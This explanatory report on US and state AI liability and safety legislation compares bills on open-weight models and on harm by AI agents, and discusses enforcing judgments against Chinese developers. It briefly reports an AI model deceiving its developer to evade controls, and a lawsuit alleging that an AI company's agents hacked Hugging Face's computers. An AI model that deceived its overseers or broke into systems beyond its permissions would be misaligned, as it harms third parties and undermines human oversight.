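SB 53 also applies only to models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, and many open-weight models fall below that. A common rule of thumb estimates training operations as six times the number of parameters used for each token, multiplied by the number of training tokens. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese open-weight model from December 2024, used 37 billion parameters per token and trained on 14.8 trillion tokens. That comes to about 3.3 × 10^24 operations, roughly a thirtieth of the threshold. The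 face-swapping programs that run on gaming laptops are even smaller.

New York's RAISE Act is due to take effect in January 2027. The version the legislature passed in June 2025 would have barred the release of models that posed certain risks, but the state later amended it to resemble California's law. Victims can't sue under either law, but New York's attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*, safety incidents under the state laws also include some cases in which a model deceives its developer to evade controls.

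### The bills in Congress

Much of the recent debate in Congress concerns harm that AI agents do without anyone asking them to. In September 2026 a public-interest law group sued OpenAI because the company's agents had broken into Hugging Face's computers. Lotz (2026), in *OpenAI hit with landmark lawsuit following Hugging Face hack*, reports that the group wants a court order to prevent further break-ins. Another California law stops defendants from escaping liability by arguing that the AI acted on its own. That law does little for victims of deliberate misuse, because a developer can still blame the person who misused its model.

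*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares three proposals that would create a federal regulator for advanced AI and let the government block dangerous models. The MONITOR Act would require approval before any release. The revised FRONTIER Act would set no binding federal safety standards. The SAFE AI Act would place government evaluators inside AI companies. Checks before release suit open models because nobody can recall the weights afterwards.

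The SAFE AI Act would also make developers liable for unintended actions that their models take against third parties. That wording fits an agent that attacks a website on its own better than a face-swapping model that does what a fraudster wants. Rep. Sara Jacobs emphasises civil penalties and emergency powers over dangerous models in her office's *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026).

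Other proposals focus on lawsuits. *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal* (Wu, 2026) describes Representative Lori Trahan's draft CLAIM Act, which would make it easier for third parties to sue developers over harm by AI agents. *AI firms should be held liable for their models' actions, lawmakers say* (Graham, 2026) reports that Senators Josh Hawley and Chris Murphy would make both developers and operators of AI agents liable for hacking.

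The AI LEAD Act would let people sue developers over defective designs and missing warnings. According to the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Section by Section*, businesses that substantially modify an AI system or intentionally misuse it would also count as developers. This would help victims of a careless company that had altered an open model, but would do little against an anonymous volunteer who removed a model's safeguards, because victims still couldn't find that person.

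| Law or proposal | Status in early December 2026 | Liability to victims | Deliberate misuse of open weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | In force | None | Large developers must plan for catastrophic misuse |
| New York's RAISE Act | Takes effect in January 2027 | None | Similar to California |
| SAFE AI Act | House discussion draft | For models' unintended actions | Testing before release, but liability may not apply |
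| MONITOR Act | Senate bill | No liability rule reported | Approval before release |
| FRONTIER Act | Revised House bill | No liability rule reported | Outside evaluation, and power to block dangerous models |
| CLAIM Act | House draft | For harm by AI agents | Depends on whether an agent did the harm |
| Hawley–Murphy bill | Senate bill | For hacking by AI agents | Both operators and developers could be liable |
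| AI LEAD Act | Senate bill from 2025 | For defective AI systems | A business that misuses a model counts as a developer |
| Trump America AI Act | Senate discussion draft | For foreseeable harm | Could apply if the misuse was foreseeable |

The Trump America AI Act is the broadest of the liability proposals. It would require developers and the businesses that use their models to prevent foreseeable harm, according to Barnes & Thornburg's *Proposed Senate Bill Could Bring Sweeping Changes to AI Liability* (2026). Fraud with a face-swapping model is plainly foreseeable, so liability would depend on which precautions a court expected. Senator Cynthia Lummis has proposed a bill that would instead limit liability in return for transparency, according to VentureBeat's *Senator's RISE Act would require AI developers to list training data*.

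The current Congress ends on 3 January 2027, and sponsors will have to reintroduce any bill that hasn't passed by then. The main AI-specific law that Congress has enacted, the Take It Down Act, makes it a crime to publish intimate images without consent, including AI-made ones. Platforms must remove such an image within 48 hours of a valid report. The law applies to people who publish the images and platforms that show them, but not to developers of the models used to make them.

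### When the developer is in China

Many of the leading open-weight models, including DeepSeek and Qwen, come from Chinese companies. A Californian who traced a fraud to one of these models would first need a court with power over the developer. In *J. McIntyre v. Nicastro* (2011), the US Supreme Court ruled that a worker injured by a metal-cutting machine in New Jersey couldn't sue its English manufacturer there, because the company had not directed its business at that state. A developer that posts a model online for anyone to download for free could make a similar argument, though this would be harder if it also sold Californians access to its models.

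A victim who won would still have to collect the money. Alibaba, which develops Qwen, does business in the United States and may have property there that a court could seize. A Chinese company that only publishes weights may have none, and the victim would then need a Chinese court to enforce the judgment.

The United States and China have no treaty on enforcing each other's civil judgments, but Chinese courts can enforce an American judgment if they find that American courts would do the same for theirs. A court in Wuhan did this in 2017 for a Los Angeles judgment in a dispute over a sale of shares. Multiplied damages would be harder to collect, because guidance from China's highest court allows judges to refuse to enforce the part of an award that greatly exceeds the actual loss. If an American court multiplied a $200,000 loss by 20, the Chinese court might enforce only $200,000 of the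 $4 million.

Suppose an American model and a Chinese model each cause $100 million of harm a year, and victims can trace 5% of it to the model responsible. With a damages multiplier of 20, the American developer expects to pay the full $100 million. If victims can enforce half of their judgments in China, and only for their actual losses, the Chinese developer expects to pay $2.5 million. The American developer might stop publishing weights while the Chinese developer continues.

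European law partly addresses this problem. A company that builds a Chinese model into a product it sells in Europe is liable for defects in the whole product, including the model. But this wouldn't help the victim of a fraudster who downloaded the weights directly.

Misusers can also switch models. Suppose misuse of American developers' open models causes $100 million of harm a year, and a new liability rule leads the developers to add safeguards that stop half of it. If four in five of the people they stop switch to an equally good Chinese model whose developer doesn't pay damages, victims' losses fall by only $10 million. Yet the American developers would save $50 million in damages if victims could trace all the harm, so they might spend $30 million on safeguards that prevent $10 million of harm.

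How many misusers switch depends on what they need. An older model may be good enough for face swaps and phishing emails, and plenty of copies are already in circulation. Someone looking for unknown flaws in well-defended software may need the most capable model available. If that model is Chinese, a misuser who gave up an American open model might end up with a better one.

Governments may also worry about which country's models the rest of the world uses. Ramakrishnan notes that open American models could help the United States influence global AI standards, but could also give foreign adversaries better military and intelligence tools. Liability that discouraged American releases would reduce both effects. It would prevent the most harm if it deterred an American company from releasing a model much more dangerous than any already available, because misusers would have no close substitute.
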